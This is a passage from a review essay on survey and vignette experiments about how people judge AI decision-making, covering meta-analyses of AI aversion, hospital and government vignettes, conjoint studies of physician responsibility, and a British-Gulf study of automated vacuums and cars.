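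The kind of harm may matter as well. Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines* describes experiments in which 5,904 people judged either a machine's actions or a human's. They tended to judge machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfair treatment. The Aachen game was about physical injury, whereas decisions about justice and media raise questions of fairness, on which many Dutch people thought AI had the advantage.

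People can also favor AI more when they make choices than when they give opinions. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, let people make a real donation decision themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another person. They delegated more often when the delegate was AI, contrary to what Bigman and Gray's results suggest. Delegating made people feel less responsible, especially if they had delegated to AI. When the decision had real consequences, participants also adjusted their beliefs about AI's abilities in ways that could justify delegating the decision.

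Bigman and Gray asked whether machines should make moral decisions, while Hüholt's participants could hand off an uncomfortable decision of their own. A doctor or judge might welcome a machine because it relieves them of such a decision, and the patient or defendant might object for the same reason. Higher criticality could then raise acceptance among those who make the decisions and lower it among those affected by them. Approval ratings from the general public would mostly reflect the views of the second group.

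### How large the effects are

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. All the studies compared how people responded to AI with how they responded to humans. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personal treatment.

The pooled measure was Cohen's d, the difference between the average response to AI and the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means people preferred AI. When AI seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, d was 0.27. In all other cases it was −0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.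 Both effects are modest, and the two sets of ratings overlap a great deal.

Two supplementary analyses divide the tasks into four groups. One drops eight outlying results, and the other uses median ratings as the dividing lines:

| AI seems more capable | Task needs personal treatment | d without outliers | d with median dividing lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.36 |
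| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.70 |

Longoni's finding held up well in this analysis. When a task needed personal treatment, people preferred a human even if AI seemed more capable. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu says that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from others.

Castelo's finding is harder to confirm. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning and emotion each of the 93 contexts involved, and neither rating helped identify which tasks people preferred AI for. Among tasks where AI seemed more capable, d was 0.18 for the more emotional ones and 0.07 for the rest, neither clearly different from zero. Logical is not quite the same as objective, though. The result is also compatible with Castelo's explanation, because people may call a task subjective when they doubt that a machine can do it.

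Bigman and Gray's claim that competence is not enough fits the second row of the table. But Qin and colleagues did not code how much each task involved morality, so their analysis provides little evidence about whether people object specifically to machines making moral decisions.

The pool includes the original papers by Castelo, Longoni, Bigman and their colleagues, so none of this is an independent replication. Results also vary widely around the averages. Even for the tasks most favourable to AI, Qin and colleagues' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67 without the outliers, so some studies of such tasks should still find that people prefer a human. Publication bias may also distort the figures. Where AI seemed less capable and the task was personal, published studies found aversion 0.83 standard deviations stronger than unpublished ones did.

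Two other large reviews are broadly consistent with these findings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average (d = −0.21), though this varied with the field and the label researchers gave the AI. *From Tools to Agents*, which covers 287 results and over 119,000 people, also identifies capability as one of the characteristics that drive acceptance.

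### Criticality mixed up with the task

Qin and colleagues tested many other features of the studies, such as whether the AI was a physical robot and the country's unemployment rate. They did not test criticality, although their pool includes a 2019 experiment by Markus Langer and colleagues on whether the stakes of a job interview affect how readily people accept automating it.

This gap is serious because critical tasks tend to have the characteristics that put people off AI. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales and to resist it in therapy. If they thought AI more capable than a human at both, d in the table without outliers would be 0.27 for the sales forecast and −0.43 for therapy, a difference of 0.70. A researcher who labeled the sales forecast low-criticality and therapy high-criticality could attribute the whole difference to criticality,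 although the need for personal treatment would explain it just as well.

Critical tasks don't always attract the most distrust. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Angrisani, 2025) found that a nationally representative panel of 1,491 Americans trusted news of advances in AI less than news of other scientific advances. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. Medical errors are more likely to kill than bad relationship advice, so something other than criticality must explain that ranking. The gap may be smallest in medicine because people can imagine a large benefit there.

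The Aachen game avoids much of the problem by keeping the delivery task the same. But its designers deliberately raised the moral stakes along with the risk by moving from damaged goods to injured people. A cleaner test of criticality would put people in danger in every condition and vary how badly they could be hurt, say from a bruise to a broken leg. The altitude experiment comes closer, because only the participant could fall. But height is frightening in itself, and fear may make people check more carefully.

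The same approach can work for office decisions. Klein and colleagues described two versions of a hiring process. The software's choice led to an interview in one version and straight to an employment contract in the other.

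## Experiments that change how much the machine decides

People may reject a highly automated system because they expect it to make more mistakes, cost more or be impossible to check. To find out whether they object to automation itself, researchers have to keep those features the same and change only who decides. The Swiss slider survey could not isolate that objection because respondents could make their own assumptions about the AI's accuracy.

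### Who decides in a German hospital

In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) gave respondents vignettes about a municipal hospital that uses AI to reduce its doctors' workload. Respondents came from a probability sample of people living in Germany, invited at random. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 3,030 people answered all the relevant questions. The panel deliberately includes extra immigrants and their children, and the researchers did not weight the answers to correct for this, so the averages are not exact estimates for the country. Comparisons between vignettes are still sound because each respondent was randomly assigned a version.

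Each person read one vignette about diagnosis and one about treatment. Four features varied at random: the level of automation (which Kühne and colleagues call autonomy), how often the AI made wrong decisions compared with doctors, how costs changed over ten years, and whether the AI was monitored and doctors could trace its decisions. In the less automated version, the AI "collaborates with doctors", and "Doctors make the decisions and communicate them to the patients". In the more automated version, "The AI makes decisions independently and communicates them to patients".

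Respondents then rated the AI from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), and from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very risky) for patients. These are the effects for diagnosis, in points on those scales:

| Change in the vignette | Loss of support | Increase in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides, instead of doctors | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| The AI errs more often than doctors, instead of equally often | 0.78 | 0.81 |
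| Nobody can trace the AI or monitors it, instead of full tracing and constant monitoring | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Costs double, instead of staying the same | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Support rose by 0.70 points when the AI erred less often than doctors, while halving the cost made no clear difference. The results for treatment were very similar.

People objected to the machine deciding, even with its error rate, cost and transparency held constant, but not strongly. A loss of 0.41 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation. The level of automation explained at most 1.3% of the variance in any of the ratings, compared with up to 1.5% for cost, 4% for transparency and 10.5% for reliability. The four features together never explained more than about 17% of the variance, so people who read the same vignette still disagreed a great deal.

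Greater reliability could also offset the support an AI loses by deciding alone. If the two effects add up, an AI that decides alone but errs less than doctors would get 0.29 points more support than one that errs as often as doctors and leaves the decision to them. Kühne and colleagues did not test whether the effects add up, and even if average support is higher, some people might still reject an AI that decides alone, however reliable it is.

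The 0.41 points may not measure an objection to automation as such. A doctor who makes the final decision can catch some of the AI's errors, so fewer reach the patient even if the AI errs equally often in both versions. Respondents may have seen more risk in the independent AI for this reason. The AI also delivered the news in that version, which some people may mind more than having it make the decision. However, constant monitoring is also a form of human control, and the researchers counted its effect under transparency, so the 1.3% figure may understate how much people care about having a person involved.

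In the hospital experiment, the average rating was 4.4 for treatment and 4.3 for diagnosis. This similarity is surprising because the Germans surveyed by Brauner and colleagues liked AI much less for deciding on treatments than for making diagnoses. The word "decides" in that earlier survey may have made people picture a machine acting alone, whereas the experiment's vignettes stated who decided in both cases.

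Respondents also rated how likely they were to receive personalised care, and an independent AI lowered this rating by 0.35 points. Ratings of support, risk and personalisation moved together for nearly every feature, as the affect heuristic predicts. The researchers did not ask about benefit, so the experiment cannot show whether people weigh risk against benefit differently when the machine decides.

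### Who is responsible in a Danish hospital

A Danish experiment seems to give the opposite result. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 adults from a consumer panel, sampled to represent the Danish population. Respondents saw twelve sets of three imaginary hospital AI systems and picked the one they preferred from each set, or none.

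This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several attributes at once and infer from people's choices how much each attribute matters. They estimate a score, called a part-worth, for each version of an attribute. The importance of an attribute is the gap between its highest and lowest part-worths, as a share of the gaps for all the attributes. A physician's responsibility for the decision had a part-worth of +1.90 and the system's responsibility −1.90, a gap of 3.80. All six gaps add up to about 7.90, so responsibility has an importance of roughly 48%, close to the published figure:

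| Attribute | Versions | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The physician is responsible, or the AI system is | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision, less so, or not at all | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for biased decisions, or not | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a physician, somewhat better, or significantly better | 6.6% |
| Type | Diagnosis, or treatment planning | 3.0% |
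| Severity | Only less severe disease, or very severe disease as well | 1.5% |

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore between August and October 2023. Responsibility (31.5%) again came first, but with a smaller lead, followed by explanation (27.7%) and discrimination testing (15.9%).

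Severity is the attribute closest to criticality in these experiments. It hardly mattered in Denmark but had an importance of around 11% in Singapore. Neither result is strong evidence about criticality in general, because both versions of the attribute include mild disease and respondents never had to choose between an AI for rashes and an AI for cancer.

### How both results can hold

A doctor may have to answer for a misdiagnosis even if software made the decision and the doctor never looked at the scan. The Danish respondents learned who was responsible but not who would examine the patient's results. Many probably assumed that a responsible physician would also check the AI's work. Others may have made the same choices because they wanted someone they could complain to or sue.

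Asking people to choose between options can also make a preference look stronger than asking them to rate each one. Suppose everyone slightly prefers having a physician responsible. If two options are otherwise equal, everyone will choose the one with the physician, and the attribute will look decisive. The same preference will barely show if they rate each option separately on a seven-point scale.

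The percentages measure different things as well. The German 1.3% is a share of all the variation in people's ratings, most of which has nothing to do with the vignettes. The Danish 46.8% is a share of the effects of six attributes, which have to add up to 100%. Applying the Danish formula to the German coefficients for support in diagnosis makes automation look much more important:

| Feature | All versions | Without an AI that is worse than doctors |
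|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 46% | 29% |
| Transparency | 27% | 35% |
| Cost | 15% | 19% |
| Level of automation | 13% | 17% |

The right-hand column shows why the range of versions matters. Ploug and colleagues left out an AI that performed worse than physicians because they assumed no hospital would introduce one, and they accept that including it would probably have changed the weight of performance. The German researchers included such an AI, and taking it out of the calculation cuts the importance of reliability from 46% to 29%. Automation still comes last, so the formula and the range of versions cannot explain the whole difference. The meaning of responsibility and the act of choosing presumably explain much of the rest.

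*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an American experiment from December 2024 in which 3,000 adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits to have a rash examined. In every visit, an AI model made the initial diagnosis from a photograph. The presence of a clinician raised the probability that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, an AI better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points. Performance therefore looks more important than the clinician, but the size of its effect depends on the range of performance compared.

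However, an AI as good as a general practitioner already gained 19.1 of those 32.5 points. Further improvement from that level, which is where the Danish experiment in effect started, adds only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician does. Whether Americans appear to care more about performance or about having a clinician could therefore depend on whether the researchers include a bad AI.

### AI in British tax, welfare and bail decisions

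*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a working paper by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), reports a survey of 1,198 people from a British online panel. It covered three government tasks: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. Everyone read one vignette about each task, in one of five versions.

In the human version, officials or judges do the work, and the text mentions delays, mistakes or inconsistent decisions. In the basic AI version, an AI system makes the first check or assessment, and the text mentions only benefits, such as speed and consistency. The other three versions repeat those benefits, and each adds a long paragraph about a different drawback: the state can no longer manage without the AI, people can hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody can see how it reaches them.

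After each vignette, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that citizens are losing control over decisions. Both scales run from 1 to 7:

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, dependence on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, decisions hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, decisions impossible to inspect | 2.66 | 5.43 |

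The favourable description of AI raised trust by half a point. Part of that gain comes from the wording of the questions, since one of the two trust items was whether the government can be trusted "to make quick and good decisions", and respondents had just read that AI made decisions quicker. The description also increased respondents' sense of lost control, which is more informative because nothing in the text suggested it. This increase was clear for tax (0.35) and bail (0.43) but uncertain for welfare (0.23). People can apparently think a government works better with AI and still feel that they have less say in it, and ratings of risk and benefit could easily miss that feeling.

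Respondents also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or the same amount. Of those who read the human version, 45.4% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who read the favourable AI version. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI in the vignette had largely met the demand for AI. This is plausible, since someone who has just read that AI checks every tax return may think that is enough. When the text mentioned a drawback, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less.

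Support for more AI also varied by task. Based on the researchers' models, an estimated 55% of people who read the human version wanted more AI when the vignette was about welfare, 45% when it was about tax and 32% when it was about bail. The bail figure may be lowest because wrongly jailing someone is arguably the most serious possible error, but the vignettes also differed in other ways. For example, only the welfare vignette described people in urgent need waiting weeks for money.

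The three drawbacks had almost identical effects, although they describe quite different problems. Respondents may have reacted to bad news in general. The texts contained a lot of it, and one ends by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described an AI that did the same work and was easy to challenge, so the experiment shows how badly people react to a system without safeguards, but not how much good safeguards would help.

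### The freedom to choose a person

*Designing AI to foster acceptance* (Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard directly, though in a much less critical setting. Between late October and mid-December 2023, the researchers asked 316 people in Britain and 323 in the Arab Gulf states about an AI agent that handles bills and technical problems for an internet provider. In some scenarios, customers could talk to a human agent instead, perhaps after a wait. In others, they had to start with the AI, which might or might not transfer them to a person later. The scenarios also varied whether the respondent knew people who had used the AI.

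Every participant judged all four combinations. The researchers combined five ratings, including trust, well-being and positive change, into a score for personal and social good, and combined perceived risk and ethical concern into a second score. The first score can range from 0.6 to 8.4 and the second from 0.5 to 8.0.

| Scenario | Good, Britain | Concern, Britain | Good, Gulf | Concern, Gulf |
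|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human alternative, no known users | 3.12 | 5.08 | 5.50 | 4.51 |
| Known users only | 4.22 | 4.30 | 6.06 | 4.39 |
| Human alternative only | 4.58 | 4.14 | 6.45 | 3.99 |
| Both | 5.24 | 3.78 | 6.81 | 3.86 |

In both samples, having a human alternative made the AI seem better and less worrying, although the AI had not changed. When no other users were known, the alternative raised the score for good by 1.46 points in Britain and 0.96 in the Gulf, and lowered concern by 0.94 points in Britain and 0.52 in the Gulf. It also raised the score for good more than knowing other users did. For concern, the difference between these two effects was clear only in the Gulf sample.

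The result fits Starr's account of voluntary risk. But a human alternative also makes the service more useful, because customers can turn to a person when the chatbot can't solve their problem. Some respondents may therefore have been rating the whole service and not just the AI. The effects may also be larger than they would be in practice, because the researchers explained freedom of choice beforehand and then showed everyone scenarios with and without it, which made the point of the comparison obvious.

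Alshakhsi and colleagues considered using driverless cars but switched to a chatbot because they thought fear of the cars might mask the effect of choice. Their results therefore cannot show whether a human alternative would reassure people when an error could kill. A 2020 study by Georgiana Juravle and colleagues, which they cite, suggests that one might in medicine. People trusted AI doctors less than human ones, but their trust in AI rose when they could choose between the two and were gently nudged towards the AI.

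### Four kinds of human involvement

These experiments cover several arrangements that people often group together as human oversight. For example, when a bank's software turns down a loan, an employee might have to approve the refusal before the bank sends it. A manager might be accountable for refusals without reviewing any of them in advance. An applicant might have a right of appeal, so that a person reconsiders the case. Or the bank might let applicants avoid the software and have a person decide instead. The bank could provide any one of these without the other three.

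Human responsibility had the strongest support in the choice experiments in both Denmark and Singapore. It is unclear what people thought they were choosing, because they may have assumed that a responsible physician would also check the AI's decisions.

The evidence for human approval is more mixed. Germans slightly preferred that doctors make the decisions. Americans clearly wanted a clinician present, though the description did not specify what the clinician would do. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested human oversight separately from the chance to contest a decision. According to the summary in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that oversight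 did. Oversight may still have an effect that the study did not detect, and it could make a procedure seem safer without making it seem fairer.

Their finding is also the best evidence here that people value a right of appeal. In the British experiment, trust also fell when decisions were hard to challenge, but it fell just as far for the other drawbacks. The evidence that people value a human alternative is consistent across two quite different populations, but it comes mainly from one imaginary chatbot. None of these experiments asked the same people about all four arrangements, so we can't reliably rank them.

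### Oversight in a vignette and in practice

Oversight is much easier to promise in a vignette than to provide in practice. Kühne and colleagues told some respondents that the hospital constantly monitored its AI, and respondents had no reason to ask who did the monitoring or how much time those people had. Bracic and colleagues point out that clinicians have a limited ability to oversee medical AI, and that trained clinicians are scarcest in the places where AI could extend care the most. People who prefer that a doctor decide may want a doctor who notices when the AI is wrong.

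In Wuttke and colleagues' tax vignette about decisions that are hard to challenge, a human auditor officially signs every assessment, but staff cuts have left the auditors no time to read them, and "the human becomes a mere rubber stamp". In the welfare version, a supervisor formally approves each decision, usually without any real review. Trust in government was lower than in the human version for tax, and probably for welfare too, though the welfare difference was too small to be certain. Both texts also described a slow and expensive appeals process, so the lack of real review may explain only part of the effect. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the appeals process the same and vary only whether the officials have time to disagree with the software.

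## Experiments that change both automation and criticality

The experiments so far changed either how bad an error would be or how much the machine decides. To find out whether people mind automation more when an error would be worse, researchers have to change both, which takes at least four versions of a system. Rahman and colleagues did this with the robot vacuum cleaner and the car, each with and without a person in charge. They also asked about risk and benefit separately for every version, which the German hospital experiment did not. Their results can therefore show whether people's estimates of risk and benefit change, whether the weight people give to each changes, or both.

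### Four vignettes in Britain and the Gulf

The survey ran online from late October to mid-December 2023. A commercial panel supplied 316 British adults and 323 Arab adults from the Gulf states. All were aged 18 to 60 and had some familiarity with AI. The British respondents were older (41 on average, against 33), and a larger share were women (70% against 54%). A bachelor's degree, finished or in progress, was the highest level of education for 68% of the Gulf respondents and 33% of the British.

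Respondents first read what automation and criticality mean. They then read the vignettes, each with a picture, and after each one answered a question about risk, one about benefit and one about ethics. The risk and benefit questions used a six-point scale of agreement. For ethics, they rated how concerned they were about the technology's ethical implications, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

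People who tested an early version of the survey missed the difference between the vacuums, so the researchers added a remote control and a human figure to the picture of the less automated one. The vignettes also mentioned what could go wrong, such as the vacuum cleaning poorly or the car endangering people. A higher risk rating for the car therefore partly reflects what respondents read in the description.

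Rahman and colleagues write that each person judged two of the four versions. But for each version, their car regressions include at least 307 of the 316 British and 321 of the 323 Gulf respondents, which is possible only if nearly everyone judged all four. People who see all four can easily guess what the researchers are comparing, and may exaggerate the differences.

### Automating a vacuum and automating a car

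These are the average ratings. "Concern" is the answer to the ethics question.

| Version | Risk, UK | Benefit, UK | Concern, UK | Risk, Gulf | Benefit, Gulf | Concern, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, person in charge | 2.60 | 4.17 | 2.90 | 3.42 | 4.66 | 4.83 |
| Vacuum, no person in charge | 2.63 | 4.66 | 3.05 | 3.35 | 4.85 | 4.48 |
| Car, person in charge | 4.44 | 3.68 | 5.18 | 4.06 | 4.47 | 5.54 |
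| Car, no person in charge | 5.16 | 3.20 | 6.49 | 4.26 | 4.44 | 5.76 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of each change:

| Change | Risk, UK | Benefit, UK | Concern, UK | Risk, Gulf | Benefit, Gulf | Concern, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating the vacuum | +0.03 | +0.49 | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Automating the car | +0.72 | −0.48 | +1.31 | +0.20 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
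| From vacuum to car, person in charge | +1.84 | −0.49 | +2.28 | +0.64 | −0.19 | +0.71 |
| From vacuum to car, no person in charge | +2.53 | −1.46 | +3.44 | +0.91 | −0.41 | +1.28 |

In Britain, automating the vacuum made it seem more beneficial and no riskier, but automating the car made it seem riskier and less beneficial. British people's view of automation therefore depended on what was being automated.

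Most of the Gulf averages move in the same direction as the British ones, but by much less. The exceptions are risk and concern for the vacuum, which were slightly lower for the automated version than for the remote-controlled one in the Gulf, but slightly higher in Britain. Rahman and colleagues did not test these differences. If we treat the ratings as coming from different people, the published standard deviations give a standard error of about 0.1 for a change in risk or benefit in both samples. The British changes of around half a point or more are therefore well beyond chance. None of the Gulf changes from automation reaches twice its standard error, so they could be noise.

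Moving from the vacuum to the car had a clearer effect, raising perceived risk in both samples. The increase was larger when no person was in charge, although this difference is uncertain in the Gulf sample. Participants in Britain rated the car 1.84 points riskier than the vacuum when a person was in charge and 2.53 points riskier when no one was.

In Rahman and colleagues' table, Gulf respondents saw more risk than British respondents in both vacuums and less in both cars. The difference between the samples therefore depends on the product and has little to do with automation. Rahman and colleagues incorrectly write that Gulf respondents saw more risk in the two less automated systems and less in the two more automated ones, and they suggest that Gulf respondents may think automated systems are more capable in critical situations.

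The British pattern fits the psychometric account of risk better than the technology acceptance model. On the psychometric account, dread rises when the person at risk loses control. A driver who hands over the steering loses control of a danger, while the owner of a self-steering vacuum was never in danger. The technology acceptance model explains the vacuum result, because steering a vacuum by remote control is hardly easier than pushing it, but not why people expected less benefit from software that drives, which saves a lot of effort.

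The affect heuristic has the opposite problem. It explains the ratings of the car, where perceived risk and benefit moved in opposite directions, as they should if one unpleasant feeling drives both. But people saw more benefit in the automated vacuum without seeing less risk, so something other than a general good feeling must have raised their benefit ratings. Perhaps they recognised that it would save them work.

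### Which ratings go with ethical concern

Rahman and colleagues ran a separate regression for each version and each sample, with ethical concern as the outcome. Concern is an unfavourable judgement, so risk should have a positive weight and benefit a negative one, the reverse of the basic weighing equation. Weights in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variance explained by risk alone |
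|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | | | |
| Vacuum, person in charge | 0.70 | (0.07) | 47% |
| Vacuum, no person in charge | 0.72 | (−0.04) | 55% |
| Car, person in charge | 0.39 | −0.31 | 27% |
| Car, no person in charge | 0.42 | −0.26 | 30% |
| **Gulf** | | | |
| Vacuum, person in charge | 0.56 | −0.13 | 33% |
| Vacuum, no person in charge | 0.70 | (−0.02) | 50% |
| Car, person in charge | 0.52 | −0.15 | 32% |
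| Car, no person in charge | 0.43 | −0.11 | 21% |

For the British, benefit predicts concern about the car but not about the vacuum. Both benefit weights are close to zero for the vacuum and around −0.3 for the car, a gap several times larger than its likely error. Automation changed how much risk and benefit people saw, but it barely changed the weights.

In the Gulf sample, benefit has a small weight throughout. This weight is about as large for the remote-controlled vacuum (−0.13) as for either car, so the British pattern does not appear in this sample.

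In Britain, people who saw more benefit in the automated vacuum were less concerned about it, with a correlation of −0.37. But they also saw less risk in it (−0.56), and once the regression accounts for perceived risk, perceived benefit doesn't help predict concern. The negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit was weaker for the remote-controlled vacuum, at −0.23. In the Gulf, this correlation ranged from −0.11 for the remote-controlled vacuum to −0.33 for the driverless car.

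Perceived risk explains more of the concern about a vacuum than about a car, probably because people have ethical worries about cars that the risk question doesn't cover, such as who is to blame for a crash. It is hard to think of an ethical problem with a vacuum that isn't also a risk, such as a camera that films the bedroom. Part of the difference may be statistical, since most British respondents rated the driverless car close to the top of the risk scale, and a rating that varies little can't explain much. But that isn't the whole explanation, because after conversion back into scale points, an extra point of risk went with about 1.4 points more concern for either vacuum and only 0.9 to 1.0 for either car.

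The weights also make it possible to estimate how much of the extra concern about the driverless car comes from changed estimates. For the car with a driver, an extra point of risk goes with about 0.86 points more concern among the British, and an extra point of benefit with 0.70 points less. Automating the car raised risk by 0.72 and lowered benefit by 0.48, so the predicted increase is

(0.72 × 0.86) + (0.48 × 0.70) = 0.62 + 0.34 = 0.96

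The actual increase was 1.31. Changed estimates of risk and benefit therefore account for nearly three quarters of it, and using the weights for the driverless car gives almost the same answer. The rest could reflect an objection to automation itself, which would show up in the constant. It could also be an artefact of measuring risk and benefit with a single question each, because such imprecise measures produce weights that are too small.

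All this assumes that the ratings of risk and benefit lead to the concern, and not the other way round.

### Does benefit make people worry less about risk?

Rahman and colleagues also predicted that risk would raise concern less among people who expected more benefit from the system. To test this, they added risk multiplied by benefit to each regression. They report that the results for the car support this prediction in both samples and at both levels of automation.

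For the car, all four weights of this interaction are positive, whereas the hypothesis requires them to be negative. In Britain they are 0.15 with a driver and 0.12 without one, and in the Gulf they are 0.13 with a driver and 0.19 without one. For the vacuum, none of the weights is distinguishable from zero.

The equation for the British car with a driver shows why. With each rating expressed in standard deviations from its average, it is

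concern = (0.41 × risk) − (0.36 × benefit) + (0.15 × risk × benefit)

Take four people who are each one standard deviation above or below average on both ratings. Compared with someone who gives average ratings, their predicted concern is:

| | Sees little benefit | Sees a lot of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sees little risk | +0.10 | −0.92 |
| Sees a lot of risk | +0.62 | +0.20 |

Seeing more benefit lowers concern by 1.02 standard deviations among people who see little risk, but by only 0.42 among those who see a lot of risk. Seeing more risk raises concern by 0.52 standard deviations among people who see little benefit and by 1.12 among those who see a lot of benefit. The link between risk and concern is about twice as strong when people expect a lot of benefit, which is the opposite of the hypothesis.

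The interaction's positive sign is probably not an accident of how the researchers coded the answers. Reversing the benefit scale would make the interaction negative, but it would also make the weight of benefit positive, and the published weight is negative. A misprint is also unlikely, because the confidence intervals for all four interactions are entirely positive.

Rahman and colleagues' data do support their broader conclusion that expected benefits can ease ethical concern about critical systems. Among people who rated the car's risk the same, those who expected more benefit from it were less concerned. According to the equation, this is true even at the highest possible risk rating, though the effect of benefit is then less than half its average size. So the averages show no sign that high risk acts as a veto. But Rahman and colleagues are mistaken in saying that benefit weakens the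 effect of risk. The two effects partly offset each other, and benefit does less to offset risk where risk is high.

That pattern is plausible. Shorter journeys or help for disabled passengers can win over someone who thinks the car will probably be safe, but they won't reassure someone who expects it to kill people. Fuzzy-trace theory would predict something similar for people who reduce the matter to "somebody could die". But the scale may also be responsible, because concern ratings stop at 10. That limit holds down the ratings of people who see great risk and no benefit, which by itself produces a positive interaction.

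In any case, the effect is small. Rahman and colleagues report that the explained variance for the British car with a driver rose by 9.7 percentage points, and present this as evidence for the interaction. The increase runs from a regression with risk alone to one with risk, benefit and the interaction:

| Terms in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Risk | 27% |
| Risk and benefit | 35% |
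| Risk, benefit and the interaction | 37% |

Benefit accounts for most of the gain, and the interaction for about 2 points. In the other three regressions for the car, the interaction adds 1 to 3 points. Rahman and colleagues describe its effect sizes as small. They also suggest that the interaction is stronger in the Gulf, but the largest difference between the samples (0.19 against 0.12) is no bigger than its standard error.

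### Criticality, or just cars?

In this experiment, every highly critical system is a car and every less critical one is a vacuum. Cars and vacuums also differ in price, familiarity, whether they put strangers at risk, and how much news coverage their accidents get. Any of these differences could explain why people saw more risk in the car. The same problem affects the interaction between automation and criticality, because controlling a car is a different experience from controlling a vacuum. Few people enjoy steering a vacuum by remote control, but many enjoy driving and may have seen less benefit in the driverless car because it takes that pleasure away.

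A better test would use one product, such as a car, for all four versions. The car could park at walking pace in an empty yard or overtake on a motorway, with or without a driver at the wheel. If automation raised perceived risk more on the motorway than in the yard, crash severity would be a much more convincing explanation.

A further limitation is that the outcome was ethical concern, which is not the same as rejection. Someone can worry about who is to blame for a crash and still get into the car. The wording also favours risk over benefit. The risk question asked whether people were "concerned about potential risks", and the outcome question asked how "concerned" they were about ethics, so an anxious person would score high on both. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the benefit question overlapped with the outcome instead, since "useful" is close in meaning to "positive",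 and benefit had the larger weight. Whether risk or benefit counts for more may therefore depend largely on whether researchers ask people what worries them or what they like.

The published figures for the British driverless car are also inconsistent. The correlation between risk and concern is 0.46, but the standardised weight of risk as the only predictor is 0.55, and the two should be equal. The regression leaves out nine people, possibly as outliers, which may explain the difference. The discrepancy is too small to overturn the main findings, but differences of a few hundredths between weights mean little.

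### Emotion and personality in the same survey

Two other 2026 papers also use a four-way design of automation and criticality, but they almost certainly analyse the same people. Both have 316 British and 323 Arab respondents, both come largely from the same research group, and Rahman and colleagues describe their study as part of a larger project. The chatbot experiment by Alshakhsi and colleagues has the same two counts and the same dates. Any agreement among these papers is therefore not independent replication.

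*Do emotions matter in AI?* (Babiker, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) also measured trust and people's emotional response to each system. People who saw more risk in a system trusted it less and responded to it less positively. Both links were weakest for the remote-controlled vacuum and grew stronger as criticality rose. Among British participants, perceived risk predicted trust more strongly as criticality rose, but predicted ethical concern less strongly.

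Babiker and colleagues then tested whether emotion explains the link between seeing more risk in a system and trusting it less. When they controlled for emotion, the link disappeared for British participants judging the remote-controlled vacuum, the least worrying case. It weakened but remained in the other three British cases and all four Gulf cases, where people who felt the same about a system still trusted it less if they saw more risk in it. This counts against the strongest version of the affect heuristic, in which a feeling determines everything else, although an imprecise measure of emotion would also leave some of the link in place.

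The analysis can't show whether perceived risk or emotion comes first. Babiker and colleagues assume that perceived risk produces the emotion, which then affects trust. According to the affect heuristic, the emotion produces the perceived risk. Respondents gave all their answers in one survey, and either order would produce the same correlations.

The other paper, *Personality Traits vs. AI Attitudes, Ethics, and Well-Being* (Rahman, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2026), compared the ratings of each system with people's general acceptance and fear of AI. Concern about ethics was strongly correlated with fear, while acceptance was associated with how people thought the systems would affect their well-being. The weights in the main study may therefore reflect what makes people afraid of AI more than what makes them accept it.

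Well-being ratings differed from benefit ratings. British respondents gave their lowest well-being rating to the car with a driver, but expected the least positive change from the driverless one. Gulf respondents rated well-being higher for both cars. Respondents evidently treated "good for my well-being" and "brings positive changes for me and society" as different questions, so a study's conclusion about automation could depend on which one it uses to measure benefit.

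Personality made only a modest difference. More agreeable people expected the less automated systems to be better for their well-being, and more neurotic people expected less from the automated vacuum.

### Job applicants and employees in Germany

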